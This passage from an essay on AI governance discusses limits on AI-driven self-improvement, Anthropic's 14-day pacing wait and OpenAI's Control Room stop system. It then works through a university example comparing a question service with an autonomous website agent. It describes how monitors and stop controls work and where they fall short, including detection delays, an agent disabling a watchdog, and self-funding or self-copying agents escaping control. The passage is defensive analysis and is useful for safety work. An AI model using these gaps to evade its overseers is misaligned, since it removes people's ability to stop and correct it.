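A proposed US law goes much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that Casar had called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Like Worley's moratorium, that ban would depend almost entirely on a feedback loop, and Congress would have to decide where the loop begins. For example, a model that fixes a bug in the software used to train its successor has helped build a better AI, even if a person checked the change.

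Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced an experiment to slow the same loop. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into improving future models. The rule uses both capability and structure, because a model's capability determines whether the wait applies and the feedback loop determines which use is delayed.

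A delay usually makes a correcting loop worse, as it did for the thermostat, but it slows a self-reinforcing one. If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about 26 generations a year, however fast everything else becomes. The wait would have little effect at first and more as the loop sped up. It would reduce the pace by only 7% if a generation otherwise took 180 days, but by half if a generation otherwise took 14 days. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait.

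Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström's optimistic case, runaway self-improvement would still need six more generations of Claude, and six waits add up to only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Waits of that length would allow four to six generations a year. The length of the wait matters less if nobody uses it to examine the new model.

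OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company has built to track its research jobs and halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room, and the computers running the model refuse the job's next request. The delay occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

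If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject requests until it is working again. This is sensible because disabling the safeguard also stops the model. Control Room already covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. At the rate Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew, they would have increased by almost another $90 million in that time. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Refusing a model's requests would not by itself stop a program the model had already started on another computer.

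### One model, two deployments

Suppose a university deploys a model from the High tier for biology and cybersecurity in two ways. In one, the model answers students' questions, with no tools and no memory between questions. In the other, it works as an agent that maintains the university's websites day and night. The agent remembers earlier repairs, edits files and pays for rented servers from an account containing $5,000. It also hosts websites for a few outside clubs, whose fees go into the same account.

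| | Question service | Website agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tier | High | High |
| Boulding's level | 2 | 3, approaching 4 if the fees cover its costs |
| Autonomy grade (Feng and colleagues) | L1 | L4 or L5 |
| Main danger | One dangerous answer | Many harmful actions before anyone notices |

Someone who looked only at the capability tier would treat the two deployments alike, and going by the structural level alone might leave the question service with hardly any protection.

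It is better to keep the two grades separate and apply the safeguards that follow from each, because multiplying them into a single score would hide information an operator needs. Suppose the capability tiers count as 1 for none, 2 for High and 3 for Critical. The question service scores 2 × 2 = 4. A very simple program that earned its own rent, with no dangerous skills, would also score 1 × 4 = 4. Yet the question service needs a filter for questions about weapons, while the program needs somebody to watch its bank account.

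| Property | Safeguards | Question service | Website agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Control who can use the model, filter dangerous requests, protect the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | Limit the speed and reach of actions, monitor them, keep a working stop control | Mostly unnecessary | Yes |
| Self-maintenance | Control the money, the computers and any copies | Unnecessary | Yes |

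A speed limit does little for the question service because a single answer could be enough to help an attacker. For the agent's spending, it makes a large difference:

greatest loss = spending limit × (time to notice + time to stop).

Suppose the agent may spend up to $20 an hour and goes wrong at six o'clock on Friday evening. If nobody checks until nine on Monday morning, it can waste $1,260. Without the hourly limit, it could spend the whole $5,000 at once. If a monitor raises the alarm within ten minutes and stopping the agent takes 35 seconds, the loss is about $3.50. Most of the improvement comes from noticing the problem sooner, so the university should probably pay for a better monitor before a faster stop.

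Even if the agent works slowly, it can cause some harms with a single action. It could delete the student records, for example, so the university should keep those records out of the agent's reach, or at least require a person's approval and keep a backup.

The capability tier also affects how strong the other safeguards must be. If the agent ran on a weak model, a watchdog program on the same server might be enough to stop it. A model good at finding security flaws might be able to disable that watchdog, so the monitor and the stop control should run on computers that the agent can't reach. They should also stop the agent if either fails, as Control Room does. An assessor who knew only that the agent was at level three could not tell how much of this protection it needed.

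Once the clubs' fees cover the agent's costs, the university can no longer stop it just by withholding money. The university should keep the account in its own name and require approval before the agent rents computers elsewhere, since a rented computer could hold a copy of the agent's software and memory. It could also set a date on which the agent stops unless a staff member renews it.

The university's control also depends on where the model runs. If the agent uses a company's model over the internet, that company can cut the agent off even if the university has lost track of it. With an open-weight model, the agent could in principle rent a computer and run the model there, and closing an account with the model's developer would not stop it. The model could give exactly the same answers in both cases.

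Somebody might later give the question service a memory, or let it send emails, and it would then need some of the agent's safeguards. Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the tools or the setting changed. The university could likewise reassess a system's structure whenever somebody adds a tool, a memory or a source of money.
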